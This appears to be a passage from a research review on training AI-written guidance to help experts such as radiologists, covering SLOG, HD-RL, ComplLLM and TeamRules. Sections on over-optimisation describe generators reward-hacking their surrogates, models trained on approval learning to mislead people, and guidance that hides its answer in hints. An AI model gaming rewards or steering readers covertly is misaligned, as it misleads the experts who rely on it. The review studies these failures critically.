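The 2026 version tests the tuned generator. On the images of coloured solids, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) rose from 94.4 to 96.9 with SLOG. Plain fine-tuning, the same training with λ = 0, reached 94.7.

For chest X-rays, a small neural network stood in for the expert. It was trained to predict 14 diagnostic labels from the findings section of a report, where the radiologist describes what is visible. A program extracted the correct labels from the impression section, where the radiologist draws conclusions. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that labels existed for only 10% of the training data.

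The network then made diagnoses from the generator's guidance, and the surrogate learned to predict which of the network's 14 answers would be right. The researchers split the labelled reports into parts and rated each part with a network trained on the others, because a network tested on its own training examples would have looked more accurate than it was.

They tuned three specialised report generators. They had also tried LLaVA, a general-purpose vision-language model, but dropped it because its micro-F1 was only 13.66 before tuning and SLOG cannot improve a weak starting model much. The table shows the quality of the simulated expert's decisions.

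| Generator | Measure | Before tuning | Plain fine-tuning | SLOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | Macro-F1 | 16.68 | 18.29 | 19.28 |
| R2Gen | Micro-F1 | 32.19 | 32.55 | 33.91 |
| R2GenCMN | Macro-F1 | 17.54 | 19.12 | 20.25 |
| R2GenCMN | Micro-F1 | 29.53 | 31.34 | 32.04 |
| R2GenMamba | Macro-F1 | 13.42 | 16.18 | 18.66 |
| R2GenMamba | Micro-F1 | 29.71 | 30.97 | 32.90 |

SLOG beats plain fine-tuning in all six rows, but the gains are small (0.7 to 2.5 points) and the results include no range over repeated training runs. The size of the gains also depends on the labelling software. When the same generators were evaluated with a different labeller, CheXbert, SLOG still scored higher on all three, but the order of the macro-F1 gains was reversed, with R2Gen now gaining the most (4.2 points) and R2GenMamba the least (0.7).

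The absolute scores are very low. This guidance would probably have been useless for the film with the cracked rib and the small pneumothorax. In the results underlying the table, the simulated expert never correctly identified a fracture with guidance from any generator, tuned or not, and never found more than 13.3% of the pneumothoraces.

Text overlap stayed level, as the text loss is meant to ensure. In the January 2025 version of the paper, R2Gen had a BLEU-4 of 0.11 and an average length of 48.9 words both with and without SLOG, while the surrogate's average score rose from 0.31 with plain fine-tuning to 4.26 with SLOG. The tuned generator evidently still wrote like a radiologist, but the overlap doesn't show that what it wrote was accurate, because replacing "no pneumothorax" with "small pneumothorax" barely changes it.

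A higher surrogate score isn't a reliable sign of better decisions either. The jump from 0.31 to 4.26 came with a macro-F1 gain of 1.5 points. In the 2026 version, R2GenMamba's score rose only from 2.11 to 2.12, but its macro-F1 rose by 2.5 points, the largest gain of the three. This is hard to explain if SLOG improves decisions by raising the predicted rating.

### How many ratings it takes

Banerjee and colleagues repeated the R2GenCMN experiment with labels for 1% and 5% of the training data. Macro-F1 was 19.72 with 1%, 20.12 with 5% and 20.25 with 10%, against 19.12 for plain fine-tuning. Micro-F1 hardly changed (31.89, 32.06 and 32.04, against 31.34). Labelling 1% of the data instead of 10% kept about half of the gain in macro-F1 and most of the gain in micro-F1.

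That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to tune an adviser on one person's ratings, but the generator may have learned something crude from the surrogate, such as to mention more findings, which wouldn't take many labels. R2GenMamba's recall rose from 29.2% to 34.2% while its precision fell from 33.0% to 31.7%, which fits this explanation, although R2Gen improved on both. Repeating the training with the ratings shuffled at random among the texts would help show whether the explanation is right. If most of the gain remained, it would not be coming from the ratings.

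Even 1% may be a lot to ask of one person. One per cent of all the reports in MIMIC-CXR is about 2,300.

### The test with a physician

The only human in these experiments was a pulmonologist (a lung specialist) with three years of clinical experience. The pulmonologist annotated the same 55 studies using guidance from R2GenCMN tuned with SLOG and guidance from the plainly fine-tuned version, in random order and without knowing which model had written each text.

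With SLOG, micro-F1 rose from 29.5 to 31.8 and macro-F1 from 23.0 to 25.3. The underlying counts are less favourable, because the physician correctly marked 10 more labels as present but wrongly marked 35 more. False reports of a lung lesion rose from 3 to 13. Of the nine normal studies, the physician recognised four with the plain guidance and one with SLOG.

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge the over-detection and note that medicine often treats it as less risky than missing a disease. That is reasonable for a pneumothorax in an emergency department but less convincing for a lung lesion, where a false report commonly sends a healthy patient for another scan.

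F1 also leaves out every label that the physician correctly marked as absent. Across all labels, the published figures give 598 correct answers out of 770 with the plain guidance and 573 with SLOG. The surrogate was trained on the correctness of each label, so the physician did worse with SLOG on the measure it was designed to improve.

The test had only one physician and 55 studies, so any of these differences could be due to chance. For an enlarged heart, the 95% interval for the F1 score with SLOG runs from 23 to 63. The physician never worked without guidance, so the test can't show whether either version was better than no guidance. The paper describes the task as annotating reports, so the scores may reflect how the texts read more than how a doctor would diagnose while looking at the X-ray.

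### When the generator exploits the surrogate

The repetitive generator in the worked example is a case of over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. A surrogate is most reliable on texts like those it learned from. Tuning pushes the generator towards texts with the highest predicted ratings, including texts the surrogate overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) links the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. In its experiments, a large model replaced the human raters. As tuning moved the generator further from its starting point, true quality first rose, then stalled or fell.

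Chest X-ray reports offer real examples, although with fixed scoring formulas instead of learned surrogates. RadGraph-F1 compares the clinical terms in a generated report, and the relations between them, with those in the original report. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on this score improved no other measure and led to very short reports. According to *REVA-PO* (2026), ungrammatical strings of common medical keywords can score higher on RadGraph-F1 than a more useful report. A check on length alone would therefore miss some of the bad reports.

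The obvious remedy is to collect new ratings of the tuned generator's texts and retrain the surrogate, as the 2023 version of SLOG does. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a simulation of four such rounds, in which a larger model replaced human raters in scoring a general-purpose text generator. In the first round, tuning the generator too far drove its true score below zero. In later rounds the gap between predicted and true scores narrowed, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

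Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling the ratings from all rounds and restarting each round from the original generator. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit the surrogate. SLOG's 2023 loop also continues from the previous version, so it would probably work better if it restarted from the original. Wolf and colleagues also used 1,000 instructions in every round, which one radiologist could hardly match.

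How far can a designer safely push a generator on few ratings? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for ratings that take the form of comparisons, in which the rater says which of two texts is better:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is how widely the texts vary in true quality, and $p$ is the chance that a given rated text is relevant to the case at hand. $K$ measures how far tuning may move the generator's probabilities from their starting values. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further tuning adds nothing to the limit and risks exploiting the surrogate. A generator tuned on few ratings should therefore stay close to where it began, which in SLOG means a small λ or few passes through the data.

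Because of the logarithm, the limit falls slowly as ratings become scarcer. If every rated text is relevant to every case, 240 comparisons allow about 76% of the gain that 24,000 would. If only one text in a hundred is relevant, as might be true of a rare finding, the figure drops to about 53%. So a few hundred comparisons from one radiologist could be useful, but they would help least with the rare conditions she is most likely to miss.

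Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this curve on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model as the rater, and the curve fitted the results closely. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for their smallest surrogate. They leave testing with human raters to future work.

A surrogate trained on one expert's ratings could also be harder to check than one trained on pooled ratings. If fifty radiologists use the same adviser, some of them will probably complain when its texts become strange. An adviser tuned to one radiologist has only one reader, and she may not complain, because its wording drifts towards what the surrogate predicts she will rate highly.

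### What one real expert would have to supply

Neither version of SLOG fitted its generator to an individual person. The ratings came from formulas and a neural network, both based on reports that many radiologists had written. The pulmonologist tested a system whose training had included nothing about pulmonologists.

The method itself would need no changes to work for an individual. It would need her data, and ratings alone would not be enough.

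She would have to diagnose each film before seeing any guidance. Otherwise every text about a film she always gets right would look helpful, and the surrogate couldn't learn where she needs help. The correct answers would have to come from another source, such as a panel of senior radiologists or a later CT scan.

She would also need to see different kinds of guidance, assigned at random to comparable films, including some that omits or misstates a finding. If the adviser wrote long texts only for difficult films, the surrogate might learn that long texts lead to mistakes.

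All this takes longer for rare findings. In the ConfGuide test set, 9 of 500 films showed a pneumothorax. At that rate, a radiologist would have to read about 1,700 films to see 30 cases, while each person in Yu and colleagues' repeated design did 240 readings. Researchers could include more films with a pneumothorax, but the radiologist might notice the increase and start looking harder for it.

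Finally, the researchers would have to hold back some films and test her on them with guidance from each of two generators, one tuned on her data and one tuned on the same amount of data pooled from her colleagues. If she did equally well with both, the tuning would have adapted the generator to the task rather than to her.

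## Training guidance on the decisions people make

The later version of SLOG rates guidance by whether the reader's decision is right, but the reader in its training was a small neural network. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, used the decisions of lay volunteers instead. Their method, HD-RL, fits guidance to an average user. With a list of features to look for, each volunteer judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post.

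### Liked, correct and useful guidance

A designer can train a model to write guidance in three ways. The first is to have someone compare two pieces of guidance and pick the better one, which trains the model to write guidance that people like. The second is to have the model write guidance followed by its own answer, and to base the reward only on whether that answer is correct. The third is to base the reward on whether a person decides correctly after reading the guidance.

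One of the posts, written by an AI, shows how the targets differ. In it, a student asks for help with a final project, building a processor in the design program Quartus, and adds that a scholarship depends on the grade. The table describes the guidance that three versions of the language model Qwen 3.6 produced for the post.

| Training target | Features the guidance points to | Author they suggest |
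|---|---|---|
| Preferred guidance | Emotional authenticity, vulnerability, natural conversational flow | A person |
| The model's own correct answer | Personal stakes, hesitant words such as "kind of", contractions | A person |
| Correct decisions by people | Carefully balanced disclaimers, calibrated emotional appeals, smooth sentences | An AI |

Nearly all of these features really are in the post, so guidance can be accurate and still send the reader the wrong way.

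People are also poor judges of which guidance will help them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 lay users answer maths and trivia questions with step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, users picked the plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random. Over 4,388 attempts and 5,584 comparisons, the plan most users preferred was the more helpful one (the one that led to faster and more accurate answers) 52.0% of the time in maths and 55.7% in trivia, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In one trivia question, users preferred a plan that told them to find a director's "biggest box office hit" to one that asked for his "major films", but searching for the first phrase led five of them to an irrelevant page.

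Tuning the plans to each user's taste would not have solved this. Users were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had personally rejected as with the one they had picked.

Training on approval can make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that imitated human approval. After this training, people with limited time approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were barely more accurate. On one reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

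Persuasive writing has a similar weakness. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 lay participants a model's predictions, either alone or with explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations did not improve accuracy, but they made people follow the predictions more often, including the wrong ones.

The second target fails instead because the model can get the answer from the post, so it can earn the reward with an explanation that doesn't help anyone else. When Shu and colleagues rewarded Qwen for its own correct answers, it identified the author of 85.7% of posts, but people who read its explanations identified only 54.6%.

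### How HD-RL works

Shu and colleagues started with 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one of similar length from the summary. The researchers used 60% of the resulting 4,520 posts to collect decisions, 25% to tune the generator and 15% for the final experiment.

Three commercial language models then wrote lists of guidance for the first group of posts. Every line had to begin with "Look for", and no list could include a verdict. The researchers kept the two most different lists for each post.

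Over four months, 2,452 volunteers on a public research website made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts. They saw each post with one of its two lists and learned the correct answer after deciding. They were right 51.3% of the time, recognising 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a decision simulator, a model that predicts what a person will decide after seeing a case and its guidance. Tuning a whole language model on so few decisions would risk overfitting, so they left Qwen unchanged and used it only to turn each post and its guidance into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each convert the list into a probability that a person will answer "AI", and the simulator averages the five probabilities. On unseen posts, it predicted 71.0% of decisions correctly, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the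 post, so the simulator captures some of the effect of the guidance.

If $q$ is the predicted chance that a person will answer correctly, the reward is

$$r=\max\{1+\log q,\,-5\}.$$

Guidance with $q=0.5$ receives a reward of 0.31. Raising $q$ to 0.9 increases the reward to 0.89, while lowering $q$ to 0.1 reduces it to −1.30, so misleading guidance lowers the reward more than equally helpful guidance raises it. The floor of −5 limits the influence of extreme predictions.

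The generator, another copy of Qwen, then learns to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r-\gamma\,\text{length}\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's adjustable parameters. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the generator's word probabilities have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ (0.04) sets how heavily this change is penalised. Like the text loss in SLOG, this term makes the generator less likely to drift towards strange text that the simulator scores too highly. The length penalty $\gamma$ is 0.001 per token (a word or part of a word).

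During reinforcement learning, the generator writes eight lists for each post and the simulator scores them. The correct answer is used only to compute the reward, so the generator must write the lists from the post alone.

### What the experiment found

Shu and colleagues tested four versions of the generator on 693 new volunteers, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 unseen posts. Each volunteer saw guidance from only one version. The table shows estimated accuracy, adjusted for the difficulty of the posts and the skill of the volunteers.

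| What the generator learned from | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| A language model's decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Its own correct answers | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| A language model's preferences | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for HD-RL is 60.4% to 66.8%, and its advantage over each alternative is statistically significant. This is good evidence that, on this task, training on people's decisions produces more useful guidance than the other methods. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because a language model chose the preferred guidance in the last row.

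All four groups had guidance, so the experiment can't show that HD-RL is better than no guidance. The 51.3% from the first stage can't serve as an unguided baseline, because those volunteers also had guidance, which may have made their decisions worse.

The groups were also uneven, with 230 people in the HD-RL group and 136, 208 and 119 in the others. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce such a split. Either the odds differed or people dropped out of some groups at higher rates than others, and uneven dropout could bias the comparison.

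Even the best group was far less accurate than the model on its own (85.7%). People made better decisions with HD-RL than with the competing methods, but the result was still far from complementarity.

### Why simulated people were a poor substitute

For the second row of the table, Shu and colleagues replaced the 21,263 human decisions with the same number from Qwen, which they prompted to act as a human decision-maker. The rest of the method stayed the same.

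Qwen was right 76.4% of the time, whereas people were right about half the time. Shu and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge needed to recognise AI writing. A reader with that knowledge can reach the right answer even when the guidance is useless, and the simulator then learns to treat the guidance as good. For the student's post about the processor, the generator trained on Qwen's decisions recommended looking for "emotional vulnerability" and conversational fillers. This list wouldn't harm a reader who could already tell that an AI wrote the post, but it would probably lead anyone else to decide that a student wrote it.

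Qwen was also much more consistent than people. It gave its most common answer to a given post and list 95.3% of the time, whereas the volunteers as a group gave theirs 72.9% of the time. Qwen's decisions therefore contain little information about which wording confuses or divides people.

Balepur and colleagues found a similar mismatch. The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent also worked better for people 57.3% of the time in maths and 62.7% in trivia. This is a reason to be cautious about the tests of MedGellan and ConfGuide, which used language models in place of doctors.

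### Whether the guidance gives the answer away

Guidance can suggest an answer without stating it. For example, "look for typos" suggests a human author, and "look for polished sentences" suggests a machine. In the first stage of the study, people recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the guidance used wording associated with AI and 37.3% when it used wording associated with people. The posts differed between the two groups, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

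The same wording may explain why preference training did so badly on AI posts. The language model used as the judge preferred guidance with human-sounding cues for 83.6% of those posts.

HD-RL's objective has no term for leaving the decision open. A generator that can usually tell who wrote a post can earn a high reward by hinting at the answer, and the ban on verdicts doesn't prevent that. HD-RL's guidance on the student's post used the words "balanced", "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured", which Shu and colleagues list as signs of AI-focused wording, so the guidance amounts to a recommendation for a reader who notices the pattern.

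The logarithm in the reward might seem to discourage such hints, because it heavily penalises misleading guidance. Suppose a bold hint gives people a 90% chance of deciding correctly when it points the right way and a 10% chance when it points the wrong way, while a cautious hint always gives them a 65% chance. If the bold hint points the right way on 80% of posts, people decide correctly more often with it (74% against 65%), but the cautious hint gets the higher average reward (0.57 against 0.46).

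But Shu and colleagues first rescale the rewards for each post by subtracting the average reward of the eight lists and dividing by the standard deviation. If four lists are bold and four are cautious, the bold ones get +1 when they point the right way and −1 when they point the wrong way, however large the original penalty was. In this example, training would favour bold hints if they were right more than half the time.

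*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) checks explanations for hidden answers by having a model predict the answer from the explanation alone. If the model succeeds, the explanation probably gives the answer away. By this test, about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another gave the answer away, which the paper doesn't consider a fault in itself. Shu and colleagues tested a simulator that saw only the post. They don't report testing one that saw only the guidance, which would test whether the guidance gives the answer away.

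A hint that gives the answer away may still help readers catch a mistake, as a description of the edge of the lung may. A separate accuracy figure for the posts on which HD-RL's guidance points the wrong way would show whether it does. If people with guidance did much worse on those posts than unaided people, the guidance would be working as a recommendation. It would also be harder to question than an open recommendation, because it would state no answer to disagree with.

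### ComplLLM and what the expert doesn't already have

Another option is to train the guidance to add to an existing recommendation. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model to pick out findings from a text that improve on such a recommendation. In the paper's medical example, an image model estimates a patient's risk of heart dysfunction from a chest X-ray, and the language model searches the radiology report for relevant information that the estimate doesn't reflect.

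When the aim is accuracy, the value of a set of findings $S$ on top of a recommendation $Z$ is

$$V=\text{best accuracy given }S\text{ and }Z-\text{best accuracy given }Z\text{ alone}.$$

Suppose the image model gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and 40 of them have heart dysfunction. With only this estimate, the best decision is "no" for everyone, which is right for 60 patients. Now suppose the reports mention an enlarged heart for 30 patients, 24 of whom have the condition. Answering "yes" for those 30 and "no" for the other 70 is right for 24 + 54 = 78 patients, so the finding's value is an accuracy gain of 18 percentage points. On this measure, a finding that never changes the best decision has no value, even if it predicts heart dysfunction.

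To train the model, Guo and colleagues first have a language model list the findings in the texts and mark where each occurs. A regression then estimates how well the findings and the recommendation together predict the correct answer. They fine-tune the model on the smallest set of findings that most improves the decision in each case, then train it with reinforcement learning. Findings that the source text doesn't support receive no reward. When no finding would help, the model receives the full reward for giving none.

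In the main human study, 232 lay participants judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They always saw a recommendation from one demographic group of annotators, and their answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of all annotators. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone (95% interval 46.0 to 53.9) and 60.9% of the time with ComplLLM's findings added (56.7 to 65.1). Unlike the HD-RL experiment, this study shows that the guidance was better than no guidance, at least for people who already had a recommendation.

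Adding a direct prediction from a stronger model left accuracy at 48.2%, although that prediction contained the most information about the answer. Guo and colleagues think people needed the information in a form they could interpret.

There is much less evidence from experts. A cardiologist and an internist discussed six heart cases in interviews and thought most of the findings were sensible. The cardiologist noticed that ComplLLM had missed one patient's history of heart problems. The study did not measure either physician's accuracy.

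The measure of value assumes an ideal decision-maker who weighs all the evidence correctly. ComplLLM therefore needs no record of how people react to guidance, which makes it much easier to train than HD-RL, but it can't learn that people ignore or misread a particular finding.

The recommendation can also be the expert's own first decision, with ComplLLM pointing out what she overlooked. Guo and colleagues mention this use, but they don't fit the model to one person in any of their experiments. It would suit the two radiologists from the first section, one of whom often overlooks a small pneumothorax while the other rarely misses one. A finding about the edge of the lung is worth much more after the first radiologist writes "no pneumothorax" than after the second does. Training on one radiologist's first decisions would therefore fit the guidance to her error profile, though not to the way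 she responds to advice.

### Adding the individual to the objective

HD-RL's simulator receives no information about the person deciding. If three volunteers answer "AI" after seeing the same post and guidance and a fourth answers "human", its best prediction is "AI" for all four. Shu and colleagues calculate that this limits its accuracy to 72.9%, and it reached 71.0%. More data on posts and guidance would therefore improve accuracy little, but information about the person might improve it more.

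The cap is only a rough figure. Shu and colleagues took the most common answer for each combination of post and list and scored it on the same decisions, only about four per combination. This calculation would have given about 69% even if everyone had tossed a coin. It should have given about 75% or more if the true cap were 71%, so the simulator's score looks surprisingly high. Chance in the selection of test posts may partly explain this.

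To personalise the method, a designer could replace $q$ in the reward with $q_i$, the chance that person $i$ decides correctly, and train a generator for that person:

$$J_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{1+\log q_i,\,-5\}-\gamma\,\text{length}\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}},$$

$$\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}=f(x,e)+b_i(x)+c_i(x,e).$$

The left side of the second line is the log-odds of a correct decision. The pooled simulator supplies $f$, the prediction for an average person who sees case $x$ with guidance $e$. The term $b_i$ is how much better or worse person $i$ is on that kind of case, and $c_i$ is how much more or less that guidance helps her than it helps others.

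Suppose the pooled simulator predicts that 70% of radiologists will find a small pneumothorax with ordinary guidance. With $b_i=-1.5$ for the radiologist who tends to overlook it and $b_i=+1.5$ for her colleague, their chances of finding it are 34% and 91%. If an extra passage about the edge of the lung adds 1.2 to the log-odds for both, their chances rise to 63% and 97%. The reward rises by 0.62 for her and by 0.06 for him. The length penalty for a 70-token passage is 0.07, so training would keep the passage for her and drop it for him, even though it raises their log-odds equally.

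Like fitting SLOG to one expert, estimating these terms takes many decisions by the same person, on each kind of case for $b_i$ and with varied guidance for $c_i$. The HD-RL data have far too few decisions per person. The website recorded an anonymous identifier for each browser, but volunteers made only 8.7 decisions on average, and just 5% made more than 25. With 25 decisions, the standard error of a person's overall accuracy is about 10 percentage points, even before the decisions are divided by kind of case. Both terms would have to start at zero and move away from it only as evidence built up.

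The data would also have to distinguish differences between people from inconsistency within one person, because personalisation can only help with differences between people. This requires the same person to judge closely matched cases more than once.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an individual simulator. The researchers train a language model on the pooled records of many students, then specialise a copy for each student, using 1,000 records per chess player, 153 per maths student and 73 per learner of English. In chess, the individual simulators predicted 51.5% of players' moves, compared with 45.4% for an existing model whose only information about the player is their rating.

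Their simulators are less suitable for predicting how someone responds to advice. The training records pair each mistake with a tutor's guidance and the correct answer, regardless of what the student did next. In chess, the simulators made the correct move after guidance 91% of the time. This shows that the simulators follow good guidance, but not that the real players would. A simulator trained this way could not represent a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning or accepts a false one.

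Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor, using the pooled simulator for the reward so that the tutor would suit students in general. Eight chess players rated the tutor's explanations higher than those of two alternatives, but the study did not measure whether reading them improved anyone's play.

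## Modelling one expert's errors and response to advice

Fitting HD-RL to one expert would require estimating how often she is right on each kind of case and how much a piece of guidance changes that. Researchers have modelled both quantities in more detail for advisers that make recommendations. Recommendations are easier to analyse than guidance because each one either matches the expert's own judgement or contradicts it. None of these advisers is a language model, and nearly all the experts in the tests are simulated.

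Let $h$ be the chance that an expert's unaided decision is right on a given kind of case. Her error profile is her error rate, $1-h$, for each kind of case. Her discretion, $p$, is the chance that she accepts a recommendation that contradicts her first judgement.

### Alice and Bob

Suppose two radiologists, Alice and Bob, read equal numbers of two kinds of case, A and B. Each case has two possible answers. Alice is right on 95% of A cases and 70% of B cases. Bob is right on 75% of A cases and 90% of B cases. The adviser is right on 85% of both kinds, and its errors are independent of the radiologists'. Both radiologists accept 60% of the recommendations that contradict them.

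If $m$ is the adviser's accuracy, accepting a contradiction corrects an error when only the adviser is right and creates one when only the expert is right. The change in accuracy is therefore

$$p\,[\,m(1-h)-(1-m)h\,]=p\,(m-h).$$

On B cases, Alice gains 0.6 × (85 − 70) = 9 percentage points. On A cases she loses 6.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A cases, alone → advised | 95% → 89% | 75% → 81% |
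| B cases, alone → advised | 70% → 79% | 90% → 87% |
| Average alone | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Average if always advised | 84% | 84% |
| Average if advised only where it helps | 87% (B only) | 85.5% (A only) |
| Average under the other's policy | 79.5% | 81% |

Alice and Bob have the same average accuracy and the same average gain from advice, but the policy that suits one of them makes the other less accurate than no advice would. A hospital that compared only the averages would miss this difference.

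The example also shows how a less accurate adviser can help an expert more, as Wolczynski and colleagues concluded. A second adviser that is right on 70% of A cases and 92% of B cases averages only 81%. If it advises Alice only on B cases, she reaches 89.1%, about two points more than with the first adviser. Bob does better with the first adviser, because he can reach at most 83.1% with the second.

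### Which assumptions matter

Whether the errors are independent does not affect accuracy, because $m-h$ equals the share of cases where only the adviser is right minus the share where only the expert is right, however the errors overlap. The overlap does change how often the adviser and the expert disagree. With independent errors, the adviser contradicts Alice on 36 of every 100 B cases. If it erred only on cases that she also got wrong, it would contradict her on 15 and be right each time. She would gain nine points either way, but would have far fewer disagreements to think through if the errors overlapped like this.

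The formula also holds when there are three possible answers. Alice and the adviser can then be wrong in different ways. If she accepts the recommendation when that happens, she swaps one error for another, which wastes her time without changing her accuracy. But the formula can't represent an expert who reads the recommendation, thinks again and chooses an answer that neither she nor the adviser had given.

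Constant acceptance matters much more. Suppose an expert accepts a share $p_+$ of the correct contradictions and $p_-$ of the wrong ones. The change in accuracy becomes

$$p_+\,m(1-h)-p_-\,(1-m)h.$$

In 100 A cases, the adviser contradicts Alice correctly 4.25 times and wrongly 14.25 times on average. If she accepts 60% of the correct contradictions and 10% of the wrong ones, her accuracy rises by 1.1 points, even though the adviser is less accurate than she is. In 100 B cases, the adviser contradicts her correctly 25.5 times and wrongly 10.5 times on average. If she accepts 20% of the correct contradictions and 60% of the wrong ones, her accuracy falls by 1.2 points, even though the adviser is much more accurate than she is. That could happen if she is most confident when she is wrong and the adviser's mistakes look plausible.

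The rule "advise wherever the adviser is more accurate" can lead the adviser to give advice that doesn't help and withhold advice that would. Using a single acceptance rate for each expert is not enough to fix this, because the adviser needs to model when that expert accepts advice. Martin's finding that better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI is consistent with this.

### TeamRules

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) builds such a model into an adviser called TeamRules, which bases its recommendations on short if-then rules. For a loan application, a rule might be "if the applicant has a long record of repaid debts and a low risk score, approve". When no rule applies to a case, TeamRules gives no advice.

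The method first collects data from the expert, who decides a set of practice cases alone and states her confidence in each decision. She then sees recommendations, and the system records which ones she accepts when they contradict her decisions. A discretion model learns to predict acceptance from her confidence and the features of the case. It uses confidence because earlier studies found that confident people are less likely to accept advice that contradicts them.

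TeamRules then searches for the set of rules that minimises

$$\sum_i\big[\,p_i\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i\ne y_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i\ne d_i)\,\big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to case $i$, $d_i$ is the expert's first decision, and $\hat y_i$ is the recommendation, or $d_i$ if there is none. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each error is multiplied by $p_i$, the predicted chance of acceptance, so the search concentrates on cases where the expert is likely to accept the recommendation. The constant $\alpha$ is the time and effort she spends reconciling one contradiction, measured in wrong decisions. At $\alpha=0.1$, ten contradictions count as much as one error. At $\alpha=1$, even a correction she is certain to accept gains nothing overall.

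The search begins with no rules. At each step it picks a case that adds to the loss and tries to fix it by adding or removing a rule. It keeps changes that lower the total, and early on it sometimes keeps a change that raises the total, to avoid settling too soon on a poor set of rules.

After training, TeamRules shows a recommendation only if the expert has at least a 50% chance of accepting it. This threshold is crude because, when contradicting the expert carries no penalty, a recommendation that is nearly always right is worth showing even if she would accept it only 40% of the time.

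Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules with simulated experts on loan, employment and census data and on two artificial datasets. On the loan data, the expert was right half the time on one group of applications and always right on the rest. She responded to advice that contradicted her in one of three ways. A "rational" expert accepted all of it in the group where she was weak and none of it elsewhere, and an "irrational" expert did the reverse. A "neutral" expert accepted advice on applications with certain features, and most of these applications were in her weak group.

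The table gives the share of final decisions on the loan data that were wrong when contradictions carry no penalty. Of the two comparison advisers, BRS learned only the task, while HyRS also learned from the expert's past decisions but not from her discretion.

| Simulated discretion | Expert alone | BRS | HyRS | TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.5% | 21.1% |
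| Irrational | 22.0% | 41.2% | 25.2% | 22.0% |

An adviser trained only on the task more than halved the errors of one simulated expert but nearly doubled those of another with the same strengths and weaknesses. The second expert accepted advice only where she was already perfect, so no adviser could improve her decisions. TeamRules avoided the added errors by giving her no advice.

These extremes probably exaggerate how much discretion matters. The researchers think the neutral expert may be closest to real experts, and TeamRules removed fewer than two errors per 100 decisions for the neutral expert. On the employment data, HyRS did slightly better than TeamRules with both the rational and the neutral expert.

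The main comparisons also gave TeamRules perfect information about what each expert would accept. In a further test with a reconciliation cost of 0.3, it learned this from a limited number of responses. It still generally beat HyRS when its discretion model was only 60% to 85% accurate, depending on the setting. But acceptance in these simulations depended on the case, not on the expert's confidence, so the experiments did not test whether confidence predicts discretion.

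### When to withhold advice

The same researchers' later paper, *The Value of AI Advice*, brings confidence into the simulation and replaces the 50% threshold with a comparison of expected losses. Wolczynski and colleagues define the expected team loss on a case as

$$p\,V(y,\hat y)+(1-p)\,V(y,d)+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y\ne d),$$

where $V$ is the cost of the final decision given the correct answer. Discretion $p$ now depends on two confidences, the expert's and the one displayed with the recommendation. The adviser gives a recommendation only if doing so has a lower expected loss than saying nothing.

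When all errors cost 1, this comparison reduces to a simple rule. Let $r$ be the chance that a contradicting recommendation is right, so that the expert is right with chance $1-r$. Giving the recommendation pays when

$$p\,(2r-1)>\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and a 60% chance that the expert will accept it, a recommendation must have at least a 58% chance of being right. If she accepts only 20% of the recommendations that contradict her, that minimum rises to 75%. If she accepts fewer than 10%, no recommendation is worth her time.

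A penalty of this kind can mean that the adviser should advise only one of Alice and Bob, even where its advice would help both. On B cases, Alice gains 9 correct decisions from 36 contradictions, so advising her is worthwhile as long as the penalty for a contradiction is less than 0.25 of the penalty for an error. On A cases, Bob gains 6 correct decisions from 32.5 contradictions, so his limit is 0.18. At $\alpha=0.2$, the adviser should advise Alice on B cases but not Bob on A cases.

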